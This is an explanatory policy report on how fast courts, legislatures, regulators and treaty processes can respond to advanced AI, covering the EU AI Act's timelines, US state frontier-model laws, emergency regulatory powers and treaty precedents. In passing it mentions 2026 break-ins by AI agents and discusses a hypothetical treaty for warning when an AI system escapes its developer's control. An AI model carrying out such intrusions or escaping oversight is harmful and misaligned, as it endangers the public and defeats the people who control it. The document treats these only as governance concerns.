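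The ALI's defenders reply that a restatement binds nobody. A judge has to find it persuasive and explain why, and a legislature can overrule the judge. Ohio's legislature didn't wait for a case. The ALI took seven years to write its restatement of liability insurance, and in 2018, the year its members approved it, Ohio passed a law declaring that the restatement was not the state's public policy.

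This reply works better for model laws than for restatements. A uniform act takes effect only after elected legislators vote for it, and they rejected the software licensing act almost everywhere. Judges can adopt a restatement without that vote, and legislators who dislike the result then need a majority to undo it. The critics are also right that the institute sometimes does more than describe existing law. When its members approved the rule on defective products, very few courts had adopted it.

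The AI principles are more exposed to the charge because so little case law constrains them. Geistfeld says they will build on existing common law, but the drafters will have to choose how to divide the cost of an accident between a model's developer and the companies that use it. The American Law Institute's list of participants includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also includes judges, consumer and privacy advocates, and Justin Nelson, who represented authors in their copyright case against Anthropic. The AI companies know things about their systems that the Reporters need to learn, and advisers don't have the final vote. Still, the public can't read the early drafts the companies comment on, because the institute releases a draft only once it goes to the members' annual meeting.

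## How quickly can legislatures and regulators act?

Legislatures and regulators can put duties directly on AI developers before anyone has sued or been hurt. The European Union took 63 months to get from proposing its AI Act to being able to fine the developers of the most capable models. A narrower California law took effect just under 12 months after it was introduced. Regulators that already had a suitable statute have acted within days.

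### The AI Act's first five years

The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
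| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for both reach an agreement | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

The 2021 proposal covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, which left a gap. For example, it classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If a small firm built such software on a large language model, the firm would carry the duties, while the company that trained the model might have none.

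Parliament and the Council therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the final Act, every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

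ChatGPT only partly explains this change, though people usually credit it. National governments had already noticed the gap. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 included a new title on AI with many possible uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have prompted it. But the Council left most of the details for the Commission to settle later, and ChatGPT made the gap urgent. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's release caught European policymakers off guard and led to the separate track.

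It took 44 months from ChatGPT's release until the Commission could enforce the new chapter. Almost 32 of those months came after the negotiators reached their agreement, so most of the delay was in the last steps, adopting the rule and letting it take effect. Some of that wait was useful because developers needed time to learn what the duties meant.

### A quick text attached to a slow law

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives them two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

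Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, two more drafts followed by March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The code was ten weeks later than the AI Act's deadline of 2 May, which PPC Land notes, but it was published three weeks before the duties it covers began.

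A developer that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while others have to prove compliance in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, which is the main difference between this code and a purely voluntary promise.

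The code's legal effect is limited, however. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, a company that follows a code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, by which time developers will probably have replaced most of them.

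Staffing may now limit how quickly the Commission can act. Its AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, but whether it gets them depends on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 4 December. That day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it was preparing its first investigations, over the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

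### How late standards postponed the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems depend on harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet a legal duty. For instance, the maker of recruiting software must manage the software's risks, and a standard can set out the steps. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, a benefit the code does not offer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must first check the standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal.

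The Commission requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The standards were due in April 2025. When the bodies missed that date, the Commission moved it to August 2026, the month when companies would have to comply. By September 2025 the bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). They explained that the work was the first of its kind, that experts from more than 20 countries had to agree, and that many of those experts had never drafted a standard.

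CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the shortcuts the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, members would skip the final vote, and their comments would have to wait for the next version.

Many of the experts objected to changes like these. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described heated debates over working methods and who could take part, and saw a tension between meeting the deadline and getting the standards right. In late November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

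The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It wanted the start date to depend on whether standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties would have begun.

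| Duty or power | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses, such as manipulating people | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
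| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruiting software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment's preamble attributes the delay both to the standards and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. If the dates hold, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

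The amendment also shows that the EU can legislate in about eight months when it faces a deadline. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, explains that negotiators gave the postponement the highest priority because of the August date. They used the same bill to add the ban on sexual deepfakes. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had been making many such images of real people around the start of 2026, and the ban took effect about 11 months later. A separate bill would probably have taken much longer.

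Missing standards can weaken a law even when it starts on time. The AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both require hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content, and California moved its start date to match the EU's. But neither law has a measurable test of "hard to remove", as Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. In their small trial of Google's and Meta's watermarks, ordinary edits such as paraphrasing or adding noise defeated detection in 19 of 20 text and audio samples, but similar edits did so in only 1 of 20 images and videos. Regulators could therefore set a useful threshold for pictures sooner than for text.

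### Three American states

US states have acted faster, partly because their laws require less. California, New York and Illinois each have a law for large developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | In effect | Reporting deadline or audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
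| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Early 2025, judging by its bill number | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The process behind SB 53 was slower than it looks. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 began as a short bill about whistleblowers and public computing power, and Wiener added the main duties for developers in July 2025. The law took effect less than six months after that amendment, but 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

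Introduction dates are a poor guide to how long legislators spent on a text. The problem is worse for Illinois, because a low bill number shows only that the bill was introduced in the opening weeks of a two-year session, and legislators can later replace the bill's entire text.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it six months later, after negotiating changes. The changes brought it closer to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the figure reported in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

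None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They mostly help a state learn what developers are doing, though with gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

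### What regulators can do without a new law

The quickest legal responses use powers that already exist. A US agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take comments before adopting it. It can skip this step for "good cause", when consulting people first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

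On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The next day, in the fastest response covered here, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft of that type pending inspection. Federal aviation law let the FAA issue a binding safety directive when it found an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, and the urgency gave it good cause to skip consultation.

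The FAA can ground a type of airliner because it certifies every type and knows who operates them. No US agency certifies AI models before release, so none could withdraw a model from use in the same way.

Agencies can respond to AI quickly by applying older laws. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law against robocalls with an "artificial" voice covered AI voices, with immediate effect. The commission responded in 18 days because it only had to interpret a word in a statute. It had also begun asking the public about AI and robocalls the previous November.

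On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data leak, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. The authority relied on EU privacy law, so it could demand a legal basis for using people's data but not a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

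Export controls are also quick to impose, since US law exempts them from the usual consultation. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. But a government can withdraw such controls just as quickly. In January 2025 the US issued a rule that would have covered exports of the most advanced model weights. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the rule.

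Recalls are often slow because the regulator first has to build a case that the product is defective. The US road safety agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Tesla could fix the cars with a software update, which nobody can push to the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Courts also limit how far an agency can stretch an old law. In November 2021, the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later, reasoning that Congress had given the agency power over workplace dangers, not public health in general. An agency that used an old safety statute to stop the release of an AI model would face a similar challenge.

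Other countries depend on old powers as well. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Four in five of the bodies they found had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Regulators usually can't enforce rules on use until somebody has misused the system.

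### How long do laws and rules usually take?

Some systematic data exists, mostly from outside AI. In 2009 the GAO examined 16 rules from four US agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. It later found that 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. According to the European Parliament, EU laws agreed at first reading between 2014 and 2019 took an average of about 18 months from proposal to signature, compared with 38 months for the AI Act.

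These averages have three limitations. The 16 rules were case studies, not a random sample. The EU figure starts when the Commission publishes a proposal, so it excludes the time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act. National leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, six months before it proposed the AI Act. The averages also cover only completed laws and rules, so they exclude bills such as SB 1047, which failed after seven months.

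There is no agreed measure of the time between a new AI capability and the first binding rule that covers it, and the answer depends heavily on which capability and rule one picks. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, but regulators built them on existing cybersecurity and data laws and had already regulated deepfakes. It is even less clear whether any of these AI laws has reduced harm. Most trackers count laws, not how many accidents or crimes those laws prevented.

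### Does haste make bad law?

Colorado's legislature spent little time debating a broad law against discrimination by AI systems before passing it in spring 2024, and then needed more time to fix it. The governor signed the bill on 17 May, about five weeks after its introduction, with a letter that set out his reservations and urged legislators to improve the law before it applied. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

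The EU debated the AI Act for years, but the law still has critics. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only gave the EU more time without fixing these problems. If this is right, more time before adoption would not necessarily have produced a better law.

People who worry more about delay can point to how the United States strengthened its federal drug law in the 1930s. A senator introduced a bill in 1933, and it was still stuck in Congress in the autumn of 1937, when a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it for safety, and officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that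 it contained alcohol. Congress passed the new law in June 1938.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, told Tech Policy Press that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". The case for acting quickly is strongest for risks like these, where the first accident could be very large. It is weaker for recruiting software, where a bad rule imposes costs on thousands of firms and regulators can learn from smaller harms.

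The AI Act's history doesn't support a simple link between haste and failure. Legislators wrote most of the chapter on general-purpose models in the last year of negotiations, and its duties began on schedule. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been in the text since 2021. Those rules needed a finished set of technical standards, while the general-purpose duties could start with a code from 13 experts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the general-purpose rules cover a small number of companies and the high-risk rules cover many kinds of product. The Commission's enforcement of the general-purpose chapter is also untested.

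*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts, few of them from industry, in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts largely agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how authorities apply and enforce them than on their scope or technical details.

Legislators can make laws easier to correct later. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the EU can lower the threshold without passing another law.

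## How quickly can countries agree on treaties?

Most treaties take between a few years and a decade. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Governments discussing autonomous weapons took 13 years to agree, in November 2026, to start drafting rules.

### From mandate to entry into force

Suppose governments want a treaty that requires them to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control. They would go through five stages:

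1. Governments agree on a mandate, which sets out what they will negotiate about and where.
2. Delegates negotiate a text and adopt it.
3. States sign the text. A signature shows that a government intends to join but usually doesn't bind it yet.
4. States ratify the treaty, which is their formal consent to be bound. Many governments need their parliament's approval first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting have to agree.
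5. The treaty enters into force for the states that have ratified it, once there are enough of them and a short waiting period has passed.

No dataset covers all five stages well. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) excluded 1,411 of its initial 1,998 environmental treaties because important dates, such as ratification, were missing.

Researchers know most about the negotiation stage, especially for trade. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, by Rose and Moser, found that negotiations for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 lasted 28 months on average, though India and Sri Lanka signed a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that agreements between two countries are quicker, and that agreements reaching further into domestic policy take longer to negotiate and ratify. AI safety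 rules would reach quite far into domestic policy.

Giving a treaty an end date may also speed up negotiations. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*). Governments probably bargain harder over terms they expect to be permanent. But they may also choose end dates mostly for easier subjects, in which case adding one to a difficult treaty would save less time.

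The table adds the wait after adoption for ten well-known treaties. They are not a random sample.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Text adopted or signed | Entered into force | Months of talks | Months from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 2 | 1 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 3 | 18 |
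| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 | 16 |
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 11 | 18 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | 25 | 31 so far |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | 32 | 363 so far |
| Paris Agreement on climate | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 48 | 11 |
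| High seas biodiversity treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 57 | 31 |
| Law of the Sea | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 100 | 151 |
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 109 | 41 |

For six of the ten treaties, the wait between adoption and entry into force was longer than the talks. That wait depends heavily on how many ratifications the negotiators decide to require. The notification treaty needed only three, and the Law of the Sea needed 60. The nuclear test ban can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States, China and India, so any one of them can hold it up indefinitely.

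The table leaves out the stage before formal talks, which can be the longest. A UN working group first met in 2006 to discuss wildlife on the high seas, but the General Assembly did not call a treaty conference until December 2017.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, have been stuck at this early stage. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members agreed in November 2013 to hold informal meetings, the first in May 2014. A formal expert group followed in November 2017, then 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 governments gave the group until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement.

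At UN talks on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed full negotiations. Activists say drones that can choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

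The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. But consensus isn't the only obstacle, because the convention produced a ban on blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before armies had widely adopted them. Few governments thought they would lose much by giving up those lasers, whereas the main military powers are investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

The laser ban took another 33 months to enter into force. If governments adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and ratify them at the same pace, the rules will take effect in August 2031, almost 18 years after the first decision to talk.

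When talks stall, countries that want a treaty can also negotiate one elsewhere. Canada did this for landmines in October 1996, inviting willing governments to negotiate separately after talks under the same weapons convention had failed to produce a ban. They agreed on a text 11 months later, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty. This approach would be a poor fit for a treaty on the most advanced AI models, since American and Chinese companies build most of them.

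### Five months after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident until 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments then moved quickly. Experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, on 21 July and finished two draft treaties by 15 August. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident.

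The first treaty requires a state to report a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, including when and where it happened and what radioactive material escaped. It entered into force on 27 October 1986. The second, which sets out how states can ask for and offer emergency help, entered into force in February 1987.

The experts could reuse much of the content of earlier IAEA guidelines. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the agency had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but governments were not yet ready to make them binding.

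Having text prepared in advance did not lead to quick agreement on a more demanding treaty. The IAEA also had non-binding safety codes for nuclear plants before Chernobyl, yet governments adopted a binding convention on reactor safety only in June 1994. It entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. Reporting an accident places little burden on a government, while safety duties can force it to upgrade or close power stations. An AI accident would therefore be more likely to produce a quick treaty on reporting than one on how companies build their models.

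### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is the only binding international treaty specifically on AI, as Schwab and colleagues note, but it isn't in force yet.

Work on the Council of Europe's AI treaty began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported, and states could sign it from 5 September. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

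Only one of the convention's 21 signatories had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The final clauses published by the Council of Europe also require a wait of at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027, over seven years after the work began.

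The convention would do little about the most advanced models. Its text (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence and most research on systems that nobody can use yet. States may also leave out activities that protect their national security. The convention applies directly to public authorities, but each state can choose how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared that it would use its existing AI Act to do so. Schwab and colleagues found that the convention places no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models on the signatories they studied.

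The convention asks states to assess risks to human rights and democracy and to give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. That could be a real change for a country with no AI law. The convention also provides for regular meetings where its members could discuss new risks without first setting up a forum.

### How an existing treaty can change faster

Once a treaty exists, governments can use four devices to avoid negotiating and ratifying every later change from scratch.

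A framework treaty sets general aims and leaves details to later agreements called protocols. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required research and cooperation but no cuts in any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments built on the convention and, 30 months after adopting it, agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. But a protocol still needs ratification and binds only the states that join.

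The Montreal Protocol added a second device, called adjustments. If its members agree to cut a chemical faster than planned, the new schedule binds all of them without another ratification. They try for consensus but can decide by a qualified majority. Adding new chemicals still requires an ordinary amendment. In June 1990 the members adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment changed the target for the main ozone-destroying gases from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect after nine months. The amendment, which added more chemicals, took effect after 26 months.

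An AI treaty could use adjustments to keep a limit on computing power up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would regularly revise such a limit, much as the European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold. Under an adjustment clause, the panel's new figure could bind every member within months.

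Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as agreement. Before 1974, two-thirds of the members of the main ship safety convention had to explicitly accept an amendment for it to take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

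The security rules written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 require ships and ports to have security plans and trained security officers.

| Date | Step | Months since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Hijackers attack New York and Washington | 0 |
| November 2001 | The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, calls for new security measures | 2 |
| December 2002 | Governments adopt the rules | 15 |
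| January 2004 | The deadline for objections passes, so the rules count as accepted | 28 |
| July 2004 | The rules enter into force | 34 |

The last three steps took 19 months, and the convention normally requires at least 18. Tacit acceptance therefore makes the start date more certain but not very early. Governments can still refuse. The World Health Organization uses a similar procedure for its health regulations, and the United States rejected the 2024 amendments before they took effect for other countries in September 2025.

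Provisional application is quicker, because it lets governments follow a treaty while they wait for it to enter into force. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took effect this way in January 1948, about two months after governments signed it. It never formally entered into force, but it governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The two Chernobyl treaties also allowed provisional application. Governments can usually stop applying a treaty provisionally more easily than they can withdraw from one they have ratified.

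The AI convention has only some of these advantages. Its preamble describes it as a framework that later instruments can supplement. But an amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it, so a single government can block one by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, a government that did nothing would be counted as accepting the amendment.

### Should a treaty wait for political incentives?

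The devices above help only once governments have agreed to a treaty. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments won't agree on AI in advance. One of his main examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A naval arms race continued for more than three years after the First World War despite its cost. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

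Leicht sees no similar shift for AI yet. The United States can regulate its own companies without help from other governments, and checking whether countries comply with a treaty could expose secret details of models and data centres. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, even governments in unfavourable tiers did surprisingly little to move to a better one.

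Long negotiations make agreement harder, because governments' views of AI will change in the meantime. Leicht points to the AI Act, which began as a technical consumer law and nearly failed when heads of government started to treat AI as a matter of economic strategy. A treaty that starts with deepfakes could have the same trouble if delegates are arguing about weapons by the time it is ready. Leicht instead expects narrow agreements after a crisis, such as a deal to stop a particular kind of cyberattack.

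Other writers want to prepare much more before a crisis. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that political will exists, but want to start on ways to restrict the computing power used to train dangerous models, including a global register of AI chips and limits built into the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise lists steps that governments could take now as a basis for later agreements. Several complete treaty drafts already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews drafts by the campaign group PauseAI and others. It also covers the opposing view that treaties are infeasible in the short to medium term and that governments should coordinate through existing institutions.

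Leicht also wants proposals ready "in the drawer", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The proposals should be narrow, written in language familiar to the officials who will use them, and easy to split up, so that leaders at a crisis meeting can adopt one part without the rest. Leicht warns that leaders under pressure can ignore experts and make serious mistakes, as they did in the peace treaty with Germany after the First World War.

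Chernobyl supports both arguments. The guidelines became binding only after the disaster changed governments' incentives, which fits Leicht's view, but having them already written saved time. The naval treaty also depended partly on preparation. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan that named individual warships to scrap, and the countries signed a treaty less than three months later.

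A treaty that limits AI development would be harder to prepare than either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START perhaps the closest precedent. START had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An AI agreement could copy both features to reassure governments that they would not be bound indefinitely. But even with a limited term, START took nine years to negotiate and more than three to ratify.

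Leicht is probably right that the main AI powers won't accept strict limits before they see a reason to. But if they wait, that reason may be a catastrophe. Governments had time after Chernobyl to write better rules, but they might not have time after an engineered pandemic or after losing control of a very capable AI system.

Monitoring benefits most from an early start. The treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force, but the organisation that monitors them has built about 300 stations and laboratories around the world, and its stations detected North Korea's nuclear explosions. If a crisis made governments willing to limit AI, they could adopt a prepared text within weeks, but registering chips and training inspectors would take much longer.

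## Does soft law lead to hard law?

Soft law sometimes becomes hard law, but it usually takes six to eighteen years. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers mostly study the texts that became binding. A crisis can make the process much faster, as when the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents became two treaties within five months of Chernobyl.

This matters for AI because many of the rules for the most advanced models are still voluntary. Voluntary rules are a useful first step if they tend to turn into law, but if they tend to replace it, a government that settles for them may have nothing to enforce when it needs to.

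### Why governments start with soft law

Governments often can't agree on a strict treaty straight away because they are unsure how serious the problem is, what other governments will do and how people at home will react. Abbott and Snidal (2009) describe three gradual routes in *Pathways to international cooperation*. Governments can start with a vague framework and add detail, start with a few countries and add members, or start with a non-binding text and make it binding later. At each step they commit only as far as they feel sure, and they can learn more before the next one.

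All three routes are possible for AI. Governments could add a protocol on frontier models to the Council of Europe's convention, other countries could join an agreement between the United States and China, or the Bletchley Declaration could grow into a treaty. But the theory depends on uncertainty falling over time, and new AI models may create uncertainty as fast as governments resolve it.

Soft law can also be the final goal. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) points out that soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty and makes compromise easier. *Legalization and World Politics* (Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues) rejects the idea that international rules naturally become more legal.

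According to Guzman and Meyer, soft law makes it easier for one government to break a rule openly in the hope that the others will accept a new one. They don't fully accept the common explanation that governments choose soft law because they can amend it easily, since formally changing a non-binding text usually takes just as much agreement as changing a treaty.

Their main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. The group was formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, and its non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India anyway. Congress changed US law to allow it in December 2006, and the group exempted India from its guidelines in September 2008.

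Governments should therefore prefer soft law when they doubt that today's rule will suit the future, expect renegotiation to be difficult, and can rely on one country or a small group to lead any change. AI fits all three conditions quite well. If Guzman and Meyer are right, international AI rules will stay soft while the technology keeps changing quickly, and the United States will have unusual power to rewrite them.

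### When soft and hard law conflict

Shaffer and Pollack (2010) show in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that governments also use soft and hard law against each other. When the United States and the EU agree on what to regulate, non-binding texts tend to lead to binding ones. But when they disagree, each looks for an international organisation that favours its position and promotes rules there to weaken the other side's.

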